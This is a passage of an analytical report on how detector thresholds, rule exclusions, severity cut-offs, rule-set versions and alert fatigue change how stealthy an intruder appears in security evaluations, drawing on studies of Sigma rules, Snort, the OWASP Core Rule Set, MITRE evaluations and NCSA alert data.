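Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, chose checkpoints and thresholds without using the test period. On four DARPA recordings, they selected checkpoints with the help of earlier attacks and set each threshold at the highest score in the benign validation data. They trained every model five times and counted only processes, because the labels they trusted covered only processes.

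A very simple detector, an allowlist that flags any program whose name or path did not appear in training, had the best F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) on all four recordings. On the Trace recording, it found 82% of the attack processes, though only about 6% of the 700 processes it flagged were part of the attack. The four learned detectors found almost none of the attack processes at their thresholds. An evaluator with only the learned detectors would have called this intruder nearly invisible, even though most of the attack processes had names or paths that did not appear in training.

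On Cadets, the allowlist performed best, with a recall of only 1%. Velox had a precision of 0.88 and an ADP of 0.87, but it found well under 1% of the attack processes. A defender might be satisfied with one reliable alert per attack, but measured by the share of attack processes left unreported, the intruder was over 99% stealthy against Velox.

The allowlist has no numerical threshold, but its results depend on what it compares. When Guerra and colleagues compared full command lines instead of program names and paths on Trace, recall rose from 82% to 98%, and the number of flagged processes rose from 700 to 690,666.

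They also varied the learned detectors' thresholds without retraining. On Theia, lowering the threshold of Theseus, their own detector, to 0.6 times the original raised its F1 score from 0.25 to 0.62, while the false-positive rate rose from 0.0001 to 0.0003. On Trace, Velox went from finding almost nothing to an F1 of 0.16 when they lowered its threshold to 0.3 times the original. Much of the apparent stealth on these recordings therefore came from a cautious threshold. But they found the better values by looking at the test results, and a defender could not have known in advance how far to lower the threshold, or whether to lower it at all.

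### How a fitted threshold distorts stealth

A defender has no labels for an attack that is still under way, so a threshold fitted to labeled test data can make an intruder look less stealthy than they would have been in deployment. Suppose that in a test the attack's items score between 0.62 and 0.80 and the highest benign score is 0.60. Someone with the labels can set the threshold at 0.61 and report perfect recall with no false alarms. Someone who has only a validation day to work from, on which the highest benign score happened to be 0.70, would set the threshold at 0.70 and miss every attack item that scores below it.

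The threshold can also be too low. If the highest validation score had been 0.50, the deployed detector would have caught the whole attack but also raised some false alarms. Moon and colleagues found a similar case with Kairos, which scores stretches of time rather than single items. A fixed threshold of 100 caught all four attack periods with 1 false alarm. A threshold set at the validation maximum, about 5, also caught all four but raised 38 false alarms. The lower threshold therefore gave analysts more work without changing the intruder's measured stealth.

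Choosing a threshold with the labels still generally favours the detector, because it gives the best result available for that attack on whatever measure the detector's builders used. A threshold chosen without the labels can at most equal that result. The size of the advantage is harder to establish. MAGIC's own evaluation on CADETS reports 99.8% recall, while Guerra and colleagues, who set the threshold at the validation maximum, found that MAGIC detected almost no attack processes in a recording from the same machine. The two evaluations also used different labels and data splits, so the difference can't be attributed to the threshold alone. Moon and colleagues did not measure how MAGIC's results change when only its threshold changes.

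### Replaying the alerts in order

Ranking the whole test period also uses information a defender lacks, since a defender has to decide about Monday's alerts without seeing Friday's. Moon and colleagues therefore replayed some recordings in order, in two-hour blocks. They used five trained copies of Velox, and an item became a candidate for an alert if at least two copies scored it above their thresholds. The researchers had set these thresholds on benign data to give at most ten alerts a day. After an item became a candidate, the system ignored it for 24 hours. A queue accepted up to ten alerts in any 24 hours and discarded the rest.

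On the later THEIA recording, the system without the queue limit raised 24 alerts, two of them on the attack. With the limit, it delivered 17, all false. Four of the five copies had voted for the attack's two candidates, but earlier false alarms had already filled the queue. Raising the limit to 20 restored both attack alerts. An intruder could therefore have gone unnoticed because of the time of day they acted, even if their behaviour and the anomaly thresholds stayed the same. Both candidates came from a single episode, so this result shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how often.

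The researchers ran a second test on a later CADETS recording, fixing the settings before looking at the test scores. This time a limit of ten kept both attacks, but with a target and limit of five, the system missed both.

In the replay, the first alert came 149 minutes after one attack began and 345 minutes after the other began. Part of each delay was spent waiting for a block to end, because the system makes decisions only then. With one-hour blocks and recalibrated thresholds, the delays were 89 and 285 minutes, each an hour shorter.

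## How exclusions, severity cut-offs and rule selection change what is reported

Security operations centres still rely heavily on fixed rules. A record either matches a fixed rule or doesn't, so there is no anomaly score and no threshold to move. People who find a rule too noisy add an exclusion, ignore its alerts because they are low severity, or stop running it. Each of these choices changes an intruder's measured stealth, just as moving a threshold does.

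### One rule before and after an exclusion

The rule about important scheduled tasks that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran discuss is short enough to follow in full. In plain words and slightly abridged, it now reads:

```
selection:
    event:      task deleted (4699) or task disabled (4701)
    task name:  contains "Windows Defender", "BitLocker"
                or one of five other names
filter:
    account:    name ends in "$"
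condition:      selection and not filter
```

A record matches a block if it satisfies every line, and it satisfies a line by matching any one of the values there. On Windows, an account name that ends in a dollar sign belongs to a computer. Until 9 December 2022 the rule had no filter and its condition was "selection", so it alerted on every record that matched the selection. After that, it left out records that also matched the filter. The change removes one alert for each record that matches both, and it cannot add any.

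Suppose an intruder's trace contains five records that match the selection. The first three, at minutes 0, 5 and 10, come from a computer's account. The other two, at minutes 40 and 45, come from an administrator's account. On the same day, a Windows Defender upgrade deletes two tasks on each of 50 machines.

| | Before the exclusion | After the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts on the intruder | 5 | 2 |
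| Share of the five records unreported | 0% | 60% |
| First alert on the intruder | minute 0 | minute 40 |
| Alerts on the upgrade | 100 | 0 |
| Precision | about 5% | 100% |

The maintainer's change was sensible, because hardly anyone would read through 105 alerts to find five. But it also makes the intruder look much stealthier, and it can reverse how two intruders rank. Suppose a second intruder has three matching records, all from a person's account, and so sets off three alerts under either version of the rule. This intruder looks stealthier than the first before the change, when the first sets off five alerts, but noisier afterward, when the first sets off only two.

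Exclusions can be much less visible than this one. Another rule in the study covers programs that read the memory of the Windows process that holds login credentials. It already ignored three programs, and in November 2021 a maintainer added a fourth. The edit added only that one line and didn't update the "modified" date in the file, so an evaluator who compared those dates would have concluded that the rule hadn't changed.

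### How exclusions build up

To find out how often maintainers make such edits, and how often they undo them, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran compared 8,234 pairs of successive rule versions from SigmaHQ, the main public collection of Sigma rules. The versions span a little over nine years, up to April 2026. For each version they counted the exclusion conditions (E_p), the values listed inside those conditions (E_v), and the conditions that restrict what the rule looks for (S_p). With Δ for the change from one version to the next, a revision counts as adding an exclusion if

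$$\Delta S_p \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \bigl(\Delta E_p > 0 \;\text{ or }\; (\Delta E_p = 0 \text{ and } \Delta E_v > 0)\bigr)$$

The requirement on S_p leaves out revisions that widen a rule and add a condition to make the wider version usable. In one such revision, a maintainer extended a rule to another type of event and added a negated condition to keep the new part from matching records with an empty field. The requirement on E_v includes edits like the addition of the fourth program to the list, which made up 31% of all the added exclusions.

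By this test, maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 revisions and removed them in 304, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended narrower than they began, 37 ended wider and 41 had no net change.

A single rater checked these figures by hand on only 120 revisions, without seeing the maintainers' explanations, and couldn't decide about 27 of them. Among the revisions that the test had flagged as adding an exclusion, the rater decided 58 and agreed with the test on 48, which gives a precision of 0.83. The estimated recall of 0.91 is less certain because it depends partly on the 5,861 revisions in which the test detected no change to the exclusions. The rater decided only 13 of these and found no missed exclusions. One miss among the 13 would have implied about 450 in the whole collection and lowered the recall to about 0.70.

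The rater also judged only whether a revision added an exclusion, so the 304 withdrawals had no comparable check. Some of them are not real withdrawals. For example, when a maintainer replaces two excluded programs with an entire program folder, the test records a withdrawal because the number of exclusions falls, although the rule now ignores more than before. The errors of this kind that the study identifies make the ratio of additions to withdrawals too low. Even if all the withdrawals are genuine and only 1,359 of the additions are, as the precision implies, additions outnumber withdrawals by more than four to one.

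Most exclusions also last. The study followed 1,584 of them and estimated that 89.9% were still in force after one year and 86.7% after three. It used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts exclusions still in force when observation ended as having lasted at least that long. About half of the removals happened within six months. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because alerts usually prompt people to review a rule, and an exclusion stops those alerts. They say this explanation fits the data, but they did not test it.

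The study found no evidence that maintainers revisit exclusions sooner when a rule is the only one in the collection for a given attack technique. It found no significant difference in how long exclusions lasted on these rules and on others (p = 0.49). But only 71 exclusions were on such rules, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

One rule alerts when a program loads a Windows library for backup copies, which both backup software and ransomware use. It has gained 27 exclusions, of which 24 were still in force in April 2026. Maintainers had only respelled the other three. One exclusion, added in October 2022, covers whole program folders, and a comment asks each organisation to replace it with the applications it uses. The exclusion was still unchanged in April 2026, so an organisation that installs the rule without reading the comment gets the broad version.

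The study covered rules but not logs, so it doesn't show how many alerts the exclusions remove on a real network. An organisation also inherits exclusions for software it has never run, which save its analysts no time. Some exclusions depend on details that an intruder could imitate without special access, so they may cover more than the intended harmless program.

### The date of a rule set is a setting

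Maintainers change what rules look for as well as what they ignore. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) followed 6,859 rules from Sigma and from the collection that Splunk publishes for its own log-analysis software. In each collection, maintainers had revised the detection logic of about 56% of the rules. Among rules with at least three years of history, they had revised about 30% of the Sigma rules and 32% of the Splunk rules more than two years after the rules were first written.

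Long and Evans then had a language model, GPT-5, judge the purpose of each revision from the two versions of the rule.

| Purpose of the revision | Sigma | Splunk |
|---|---|---|
| Find more attacks | 41.3% | 35.9% |
| Reduce false positives | 30.2% | 18.0% |
| Both at once | 12.0% | 11.4% |
| Unclear from the text | 16.5% | 34.6% |

They checked the labels mainly for consistency with the model's other answers and with a separate analysis of the rules' structure. These checks are good evidence that the logic changed, but weaker evidence of why. The Splunk figure for false positives is probably too low, because the model labelled some narrowing revisions as unclear.

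Maintainers can mostly widen the rules in a collection and still keep adding exclusions, because one revision can do both. For example, one Sigma rule detects renamed copies of sensitive programs and has to ignore the same programs under their normal names. When its maintainers added a program to the list of targets, they usually added its ordinary file name to the exclusions too. Six of the rule's seven classifiable revisions both widened and narrowed it.

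A newer rule set is not reliably stricter or more lenient than an older one. In about 30% of all the Sigma rules and 26% of the Splunk rules that Long and Evans examined, revisions had switched at least once between finding more attacks and reducing false positives. In Sigma, the median gap between successive false-positive fixes was 32 days, compared with 125 days between successive revisions that widened a rule, so a rule can narrow several times before anyone widens it again.

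Three successive versions of a Splunk rule for new administrator accounts could treat the same intrusion differently. The rule checks for the creation of an account and the addition of an account to the administrators' group. In the first version, either event alone could produce a result. The second required both within two hours, and the third went back to the earlier form. An intruder who only added an existing account to the group could set off an alert under the first and third versions but not under the second.

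Other revisions make a rule match entirely different events. A Sigma rule for changes to Windows Defender's exclusion list originally read events from Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool, and later switched to Defender's events. If a recording contains Sysmon events but no Defender events, only the old version can raise an alert. A Splunk rule for unusual bursts of activity on cloud servers switched from detecting when servers are created to detecting when they are deleted. Neither version is stricter than the other, but an intruder who only created servers, or only deleted them, would look noisy or silent depending on which version was in use.

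Mistakes in a rule can be introduced and removed within days. Long and Evans found 383 cases in Sigma and 712 in the Splunk collection in which one revision changed a rule's structure and the next restored it. In Sigma, 45% of the restorations came within 24 hours. The Splunk cases they inspected by hand often expressed the same logic in a different way. But in the Splunk rule about new access keys for Amazon's cloud, one revision briefly reversed the test for a match, and another added a stray word that the next revision removed. A label such as "Sigma rules, July 2024" is therefore too imprecise for repeating a measurement. Repeating it requires the exact revision and any separate filter files, because Sigma has allowed exclusions outside the rules since August 2024.

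Commercial detection rules also change over time. According to Cisco's *Intrusion rule updates*, an update can switch an existing rule on or off by default, and a customer can import only an update newer than the one installed. An evaluator who wants to score next year's intrusion with this year's rules should therefore keep a copy of the whole system. Elastic's *Update v8.19.21*, the release notes for one version of the company's ready-made rules, lists new rules for oversized encoded commands and unusual activity in Amazon accounts. The same trace could trigger either rule after the update but not before.

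Relabelling rules can change a score even if the detection logic stays the same. In April 2026 SigmaHQ relabelled its rules to match a new version of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour, in which the category "Defense Evasion" had become "Stealth". Anyone who counted alerts by category name would have seen the count for "Defense Evasion" drop to zero.

### Severity cut-offs

Many teams run a large rule set but look only at the more serious alerts. The effect of this cut-off depends on what the severity number means, which varies by product. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues separate three kinds of score. Confidence is how likely an alert is to concern an attack, severity is how much damage the attack could do, and risk combines the two. Of the products they studied, Carbon Black has a severity score, Splunk has a risk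 score, and Elastic has both.

An anomaly threshold removes the least unusual events first, whereas a severity cut-off may remove reliable alerts about early, low-damage steps and keep doubtful alerts about more serious ones. An intruder who spends a week exploring the network and an hour stealing data could therefore look stealthy for that whole week.

Virkud and colleagues counted the ATT&CK techniques for which each of the three commercial products had at least one rule in October 2022. The products covered between 48% and 55% of the 191 techniques ATT&CK then listed. A cut-off that excluded low- and medium-risk rules reduced coverage to 25–26%.

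Coverage here counts the techniques that someone has tagged a rule with, not the attacks detected, and the same study found that products tag rules for the same threat differently. In each product, roughly one covered technique in ten had only a single rule. Removing that rule would hide an intruder only if they used that technique. Halved coverage therefore doesn't show that any intruder became twice as stealthy.

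Wazuh's cut-offs for storing an alert (3 by default) and emailing it (12 by default) can each be set to any whole number from 1 to 16. According to Wazuh's *Rules classification*, level 3 includes successful logins. The example configuration in Wazuh's *Alert threshold* sets the storage cut-off at 6. With that setting, Wazuh stores no alert for a login that matches only a level 3 rule, whether the login is by an intruder with a stolen password or by an employee. Rule writers use level 0 for events they want to ignore to avoid false positives. Because the lowest cut-off is 1, changing the cut-off can't make Wazuh report those events. Level 0 rules therefore act like exclusions, and an evaluator has to edit the rules to test their effect.

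Each Sigma rule has a level from informational to critical. The certutil rule from the start of this report is rated medium, so a team that runs only high and critical rules would get no alert from it, whatever its exclusions.

### Rule packages, policies and ladders

SigmaHQ packages its rules by level, by type and by how well tested they are, and its *Releases* advises newcomers to start with the "Core" package. The types matter for scoring because some rules are not meant for alerting. Threat-hunting rules match broad patterns to give an analyst somewhere to start looking, and SigmaHQ says not to run them for alerts. *Sigma-Hunter* (Davaslioglu and Kompella, 2026) counted only 130 of them among 3,635 rules, but because they match so broadly, an evaluator who counts their matches as alerts could make an ordinary intruder look much noisier than the same intruder would look to a team following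 SigmaHQ's advice.

Several settings are easiest to compare when they are nested, so that each one produces every alert the previous one did and possibly more.

Cisco maintains Snort, a widely used detector for network traffic, and describes four policies that select its rules mainly by the severity and age of the software vulnerability concerned. Severity here means the CVSS score, a standard rating from 0 to 10.

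- Connectivity over Security requires a score of 10 and a vulnerability from the current year or the two before it.
- Balanced, the default, accepts a score of 9 or more from the same years. It adds certain categories, such as SQL injection, whatever the age of the vulnerability.
- Security over Connectivity accepts 8 or more and goes back one year further.
- Maximum Detection adds nearly all active rules. Cisco intends it for test environments and normally doesn't investigate its false positives.

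Each policy includes the ones before it, so a laboratory that tests with Maximum Detection will find an intruder at least as noisy as it would with the default policy, Balanced. Cisco wants new customers to get a very good block rate when they try Balanced with public evaluation tools. Testers who use those tools may therefore set off more alerts than an attacker with less familiar methods, though Cisco gives no figures.

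The ranking of policies holds only within one release. For example, the rule for a 2017 vulnerability with a score of 9 and no special category met the criteria for Balanced in 2019 but not in 2020, when only Security over Connectivity still covered vulnerabilities that old. If Cisco removed the rule from Balanced at the yearly review, the same attack would have raised one fewer alert even though nobody at the organisation had changed the policy. Cisco makes exceptions for individual rules, so the published criteria alone aren't enough to determine which rules were running.

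The newer Snort 3 also lets administrators set a level from 0 (no rules) to 4 (all rules) for each group of rules, according to Cisco's threat research team, Talos. If an administrator raises every group together, each higher setting includes all the rules in the lower ones. But if one administrator raises only the malware group and another raises only the group for file attacks, each setting includes rules that the other lacks.

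The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) is a free rule set for web application firewalls, which inspect web requests and can block them. CRS's *Paranoia Levels* describes four levels, each of which adds rules to the one below. According to CRS, level 1, the default, hardly ever raises a false alarm, while level 4 flags a lot of legitimate traffic and could take many weeks to tune. CRS describes the false alarms at each level in these general terms and gives no measured rates.

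A matching rule doesn't block a request by itself. As CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* explains, it adds 2 to 5 points, depending on its severity, and the firewall blocks the request if the total reaches a threshold, which is 5 by default. Let B(p) be a request's total at paranoia level p. The firewall blocks the request when

$$B(p) \ge t, \qquad B(1) \le B(2) \le B(3) \le B(4)$$

Raising the paranoia level p or lowering the threshold t can only block more requests. Raising both can block some new requests while letting through others that were blocked before. Suppose one request matches a single critical rule at level 1 and gets 5 points at every level. Another gets 3 points at level 1 and 7 more from rules at level 3, for a total of 10. At level 1 with a threshold of 5, the firewall blocks only the first request. At level 3 with a threshold of 10, it blocks only the second. CRS advises against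 raising both in this way because some attacks match only one rule and won't reach a threshold of 10 at any paranoia level.

Vendors who build CRS into their products don't always keep its defaults. Cloudflare offers thresholds of 25, 40 and 60, with 40 as the default. A request would need to match eight critical rules, at 5 points each, to reach 40. According to CRS, a real SQL injection attack (sending commands to a database through a web form) ordinarily scores 15 or 20. If both products scored requests the same way, CRS would block this attack by default, but Cloudflare would let it through even at its strictest threshold. New installations can be more lenient still, because administrators often start with a threshold as high as 10,000 and lower it step by step.

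The result also depends on whether an evaluator counts blocks or matches. The firewall normally logs each match even when it doesn't block the request, so counting blocks gives a lower number. An optional setting called early blocking lowers the number of logged matches further, because the firewall rejects a request as soon as the headers reach the threshold and doesn't record any matches in the body. The number of blocked requests doesn't fall, but the attacker looks quieter in the log.

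CRS lets an administrator run the rules of a higher paranoia level without counting their points towards blocking, which is particularly useful for re-scoring. An evaluator could use this to record what level 3 would have matched during a live test while blocking only at level 1. The extra rules then can't affect the intruder's behaviour unless defenders react to what those rules log.

| Setting | Default | Nested? |
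|---|---|---|
| Wazuh level cut-off | 3 (stored), 12 (emailed) | Yes |
| Sigma level cut-off | Depends on the package | Yes, if rule type and status stay the same |
| Snort policy | Balanced | Yes, within one release |
| CRS paranoia level | 1 | Yes, if threshold and exclusions stay the same |
| CRS threshold for requests | 5 | Yes, if paranoia level and exclusions stay the same |
| Date of the rule set | Latest installed | No |

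An organisation that moves to paranoia level 3 will write many exclusions, and some may also disable rules from level 1. Its tuned level 3 configuration can then miss a request that an untuned level 1 configuration would have blocked.

### One emulated attack before and after a configuration change

MITRE's product evaluations include a day for configuration changes and retests, so they show how tuning can change the score of a single attack. MITRE marks the resulting detections with a "configuration change" modifier. Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* argues that buyers should treat these detections as information only, because a real security team doesn't get a second chance to detect the same attack step. Palo Alto Networks sells a competing product, but the argument is sound for buyers. For someone measuring stealth, the second run is valuable because the attack script stays the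 same.

Sophos announced that it had detected all 90 of the attack's sub-steps in the 2025 round, and noted in a footnote that this result came from the configuration-change run. Trend Micro's headline results, including 100% coverage of the major attack steps, also came after configuration changes. Cybereason claims 100% detection without any changes. All three are marketing statements, and they describe products at different stages of tuning. The emulated attacker scores zero against Sophos's product after the changes if stealth is measured as the share of its actions that went unreported. That score doesn't measure its stealth against the product's original settings or those a customer uses. The vendor has also seen the attack by the second run, so some of the improvement may be specific to that attack.

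High detection rates are easy to reach if false alarms aren't penalized. In earlier rounds of MITRE's evaluations, some vendors issued thousands of alerts in a single scenario, according to Forrester. In 2024 MITRE therefore added harmless background activity, tracked false positives and began to publish the number of alerts in each scenario by severity. Some of the harmless activity used methods that attackers also use, such as AppleScript, Apple's language for automating tasks on a Mac.

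William Booth, who runs the evaluations, said that some of the 19 vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates, according to CyberScoop. If both rates are shares of the actions tested, these products were more likely to alert on a harmless test action than on a step of the attack. Both an attacker and an administrator would therefore score as noisy against such a product. These rates can't be applied to an ordinary network, because MITRE chose at least some of the harmless actions for their resemblance to attacks.

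For the 2025 round, MITRE (2025) changed its detection scoring to favour reliable alerts that give analysts useful context. The evaluations still included noise and false-positive tests, according to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, but only 11 vendors took part. A vendor's result may have changed between the two rounds because of a better product or different settings, but the vendor also faced different attackers and a different scoring method. Comparing the first run with the configuration-change run within one round avoids most of these problems, provided that the reader compares false positives and alert volume as well as detections.

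## What is known about alert fatigue and its effect on tuning

Teams often make their detectors less strict because they get too many alerts. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, a term that combines three claims: security operations centres receive more alerts than they can examine, analysts feel overloaded, and overloaded analysts miss attacks. The evidence for high volume is good, and analysts report feeling overloaded, but there is little evidence on how many attacks they miss as a result.

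### How many alerts there are

Some of the most detailed public figures come from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115.6 million alerts that the network monitor Zeek raised there on 1,329 days between April 2018 and July 2022. Zeek raised an average of about 134,700 alerts a day until August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020. The later rules were better tuned to reduce alerts, but a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) also scanned the network heavily in the earlier period, so the fall can't all be attributed to tuning.

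In the later period, the centre also had software that dealt with 45% of alerts automatically by blocking the addresses behind them. That left about 13,800 alerts a day for a team of nine. If all nine worked eight hours and spent ten minutes on each alert, they would get through 432 a day, or about 3%. At 20 seconds each, they would get through nearly all of them. Both speeds are realistic for some alerts. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on an AI system for investigating alerts, found that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes for a high-severity one. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023), people took 16 to 21 seconds on average to judge simple alerts. The number of alerts alone therefore doesn't show how many go unread.

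Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later period by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

About 0.01% of the alerts were on successful attacks. One intruder, who scanned and guessed passwords from a compromised server, set off 1,101 of those 1,114 alerts. Without that intruder, the share would have been about 0.0001%. If failed attempts also count as attacks, precision rises from 0.01% to at least 27%.

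NCSA's network is unusually open because researchers elsewhere need to reach its computers. The NCSA data also cover only network alerts, leaving out alerts from endpoints (individual computers). In the *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), from the security training organisation SANS, 85% of respondents said that endpoint alerts were their main trigger for a response.

*Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues, 2025) found a similar imbalance at a commercial security operations centre. The study covered about 30 million alerts from two of the centre's customers over 390 days. The centre reported 42 incidents in that time, or one for roughly every 700,000 alerts. Its analysts saw fewer alerts, because the total includes those from rules the centre had already suppressed as too noisy.

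### What analysts mean by a false positive

In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres. Fourteen survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve agreed that most intrusion detectors produce an overwhelming number of alerts, and four disagreed. The sample was small, and the researchers reached participants through senior staff, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

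False positives were the leading operational burden in the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), which suggests that tuning has not kept pace with the growth in detection coverage. Staffing was the top challenge in SANS's 2026 survey, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*. Having too few people can overload a team, as can having too many alerts.

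The "99%" is the share of alerts that don't concern an attack, not how often the rules are wrong. The people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. For example, a rule may correctly report a vulnerable version of Java that the organisation has decided to keep because an old system depends on it.

Suppose 100 alerts consist of one attack, 80 benign triggers (legitimate activity that a rule was written to match) and 19 mistaken matches. The benign triggers and mistaken matches are all false positives, so the false positives make up 99% of the alerts, but the rules matched what their writers intended 81 times. Better pattern matching could remove at most the 19 mistaken matches. Removing the 80 benign triggers requires information about the organisation, which someone usually has to add as an exclusion.

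At NCSA, the benign triggers included 2.7 million alerts set off by outside security firms testing the network with the centre's agreement. Another 2.6 million were notices that logging had failed, which are not really false alarms about an attack. Yang and colleagues needed help from two of the centre's analysts to identify the benign triggers, some of which were undocumented. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the automatic blocking.

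This matters for stealth tests because the testers' own machines may be on a list of addresses to ignore. If they are, the test will produce few alerts or none, however noisy the intruder is.

### Whether overload makes analysts miss attacks

Layman and Roden ran one of the few controlled experiments on false alarms and missed attacks. They recruited 52 volunteers, mainly through university courses and mailing lists, and excluded one from the analysis for failing an attention check. Each participant reviewed 50 simulated alerts about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time, and decided which alerts to pass to a senior analyst. Half of the alerts were false in one group, and 86% were false in the other.

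| | 50% false (25 people) | 86% false (26 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, median | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Recall, mean | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Precision, median | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Correct decisions, median | 74% | 76% |
| Time for all alerts, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Mean recall was nine points lower in the group with more false alarms, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.098). Each person in that group saw only seven attacks, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

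The fall in precision is significant, but most of it follows from the mix of alerts. The first group's medians imply that its members wrongly passed on about 21% of the false alarms. Someone who judged seven attacks and 43 false alarms with the same error rates would have a precision of about 0.39, close to the 0.33 the researchers measured. The participants may therefore have judged individual alerts about as well in both groups.

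The extra time is more worrying, because a real team that took 40% longer per alert would get through nearly 30% fewer alerts in a shift. However, the experiment lasted less than an hour, so it provides little evidence about fatigue over a working day.

Attacks are also much rarer in real queues than in either group. Layman and Roden cite an email experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at spotting attacks only when 99% of the messages were harmless. They also cite a study by Dutt and colleagues that trained people on sets of alerts in which either 52% or 12% were real, then tested everyone on a set in which 32% were real. People trained on the 12% set found fewer attacks in the test and raised more false alarms. Experience of a noisy queue might therefore affect an analyst's judgement even after the detectors have been tuned.

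Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*, found only three simulations that test how well people keep their attention on a security console, and considered all of them oversimplified. In one experiment, 20 military and civilian defenders completed four 40-minute sessions, and their performance declined over time. Another experiment varied how often a suspicious event appeared (5% or 20% of events) and how fast events arrived (8 or 16 a minute). By the end, participants were finding about 44% of suspicious events when these were rare and events arrived fast, compared with about 78% in each of the other three conditions. A detection setting that produces many false alarms creates the same combination, because attacks become a smaller share of the queue and alerts arrive faster. But the participants were matching addresses and port numbers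 on a screen, which is much simpler than an investigation.

People also miss rare targets in other kinds of work. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets in a visual search when targets are present at most 10% of the time. In one study of seven attempts to reduce this effect, only adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. The observers seem to have become more willing to report a target, much like a detector with a lower threshold.

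Experiments with working analysts remain hard to arrange. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) outlines a 40-person study but leaves it to future work, citing limited resources and ethics review requirements. Analysts plausibly miss more attacks when real ones are rare and the queue moves fast, but an evaluator can't estimate how many more from these experiments.

Records of real attacks can't settle the question either, because they leave out attacks that nobody discovered. Of the 11 successful attacks at NCSA between 2018 and 2022, the team found seven through Zeek. It missed the other four at first because Zeek raised no relevant alert, and learned of them from users or other parties. A less tired analyst reading Zeek's alerts would not have found those four.

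### How workload shapes the rules

*Alert Alchemy* (Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence that workload affects tuning. It is based on interviews with 17 professionals at nine organisations who write or manage rules for network detectors. All 17 judged a rule by how many alerts it raised, and 16 by how many of these were false. Only three named missed attacks as a main concern, and one of them worked in incident response, where people deal with the consequences.

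False alarms are easier to count than missed attacks. One organisation tests new rules on the networks of several of its biggest customers and takes a lack of alerts as a sign that a rule is well written. This protects analysts from a flood of false alarms, but a rule with a mistake that stops it from ever matching would also pass.

Teams usually can't edit the rules they buy because the next update would overwrite their changes, so they switch off the noisy ones. One vendor released a rule that treated any use of SMB1, an outdated file-sharing protocol, as malicious. Many companies still used SMB1 legitimately, and the resulting alerts overwhelmed one organisation in the study. Another interviewee said the team would turn off a rule that kept them from sleeping. Rules switched off this way can stay off, just as exclusions usually stay in place.

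The interviewees tolerated more false alerts when a threat was severe. One would accept a rule that was wrong half the time if it caught a serious attack early, and another described rushing to write looser rules when a severe new threat appeared. An intruder who uses a method recently in the news might therefore set off more alerts than an equally careful intruder who uses an older one.

One team could process about 300 alerts a day, almost exactly the number its commercial rules produced. Its front-line analysts passed about five of those on to more senior analysts. Adding rules would have increased nominal coverage but produced more alerts than the team could read. These interviews help explain why people choose lenient settings, but they don't measure how many attacks the teams miss as a result.

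Some rules can be made quieter without losing many attacks. Teuwen and colleagues examined the noisiest rules at the commercial centre, derived six design principles from them and tested how these related to workload. They measured a rule's unnecessary workload as

$$W = \frac{\text{alerts raised} - \text{incidents detected}}{\text{days active}}$$

Rules created more work if they matched something that merely tends to accompany an attack, if they didn't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, or if they had no throttling (a limit on how often a rule may alert). Rules also created more work if they matched a general feature of malicious behaviour, which designers do to catch more variants. For these rules, a team still has to choose between catching more variants and getting fewer alerts.

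The researchers reported that applying the principles at the centre reduced the workload while maintaining coverage. The evidence is weaker for coverage than for workload. The centre believed, from its dealings with customers, that it had missed no incidents, but customers wouldn't have complained about intrusions they hadn't noticed.

Even a harmless improvement in rule design can change a stealth score. Of the 1,101 alerts on the noisy NCSA intruder, 1,069 were of one type, for attempts to log in to web servers. Limiting that rule to one alert an hour would have reduced the intruder's total to about 36. The analysts would have lost almost no information, but an evaluator counting alerts would have recorded a 97% drop. Similarly, if a rule ignores failed attacks and an intruder tries 50 exploits but succeeds with only one, the count leaves out the 49 failures, which may be the clearest sign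 that the intruder was careless.

### Alerts raised, read and acted on

If nobody reads an alert, the defenders miss an intruder that their tools detected. An evaluator can score stealth by the alerts that the detectors raised, the alerts that someone read, or the alerts that led to a response. These scores can differ a lot for the same intrusion.

In one noisy intrusion at NCSA, the attacker connected to a database server at 03:42 on 10 November 2021 through an account with no password.

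| Event | Time | Since the connection |
|---|---|---|
| First alert | 03:44 | 2 minutes |
| Alert on the attacker's own address, automatic block | 03:59 | 17 minutes |
| Analyst recognises the attack and cuts off the server | 07:11 | 3 hours 29 minutes |

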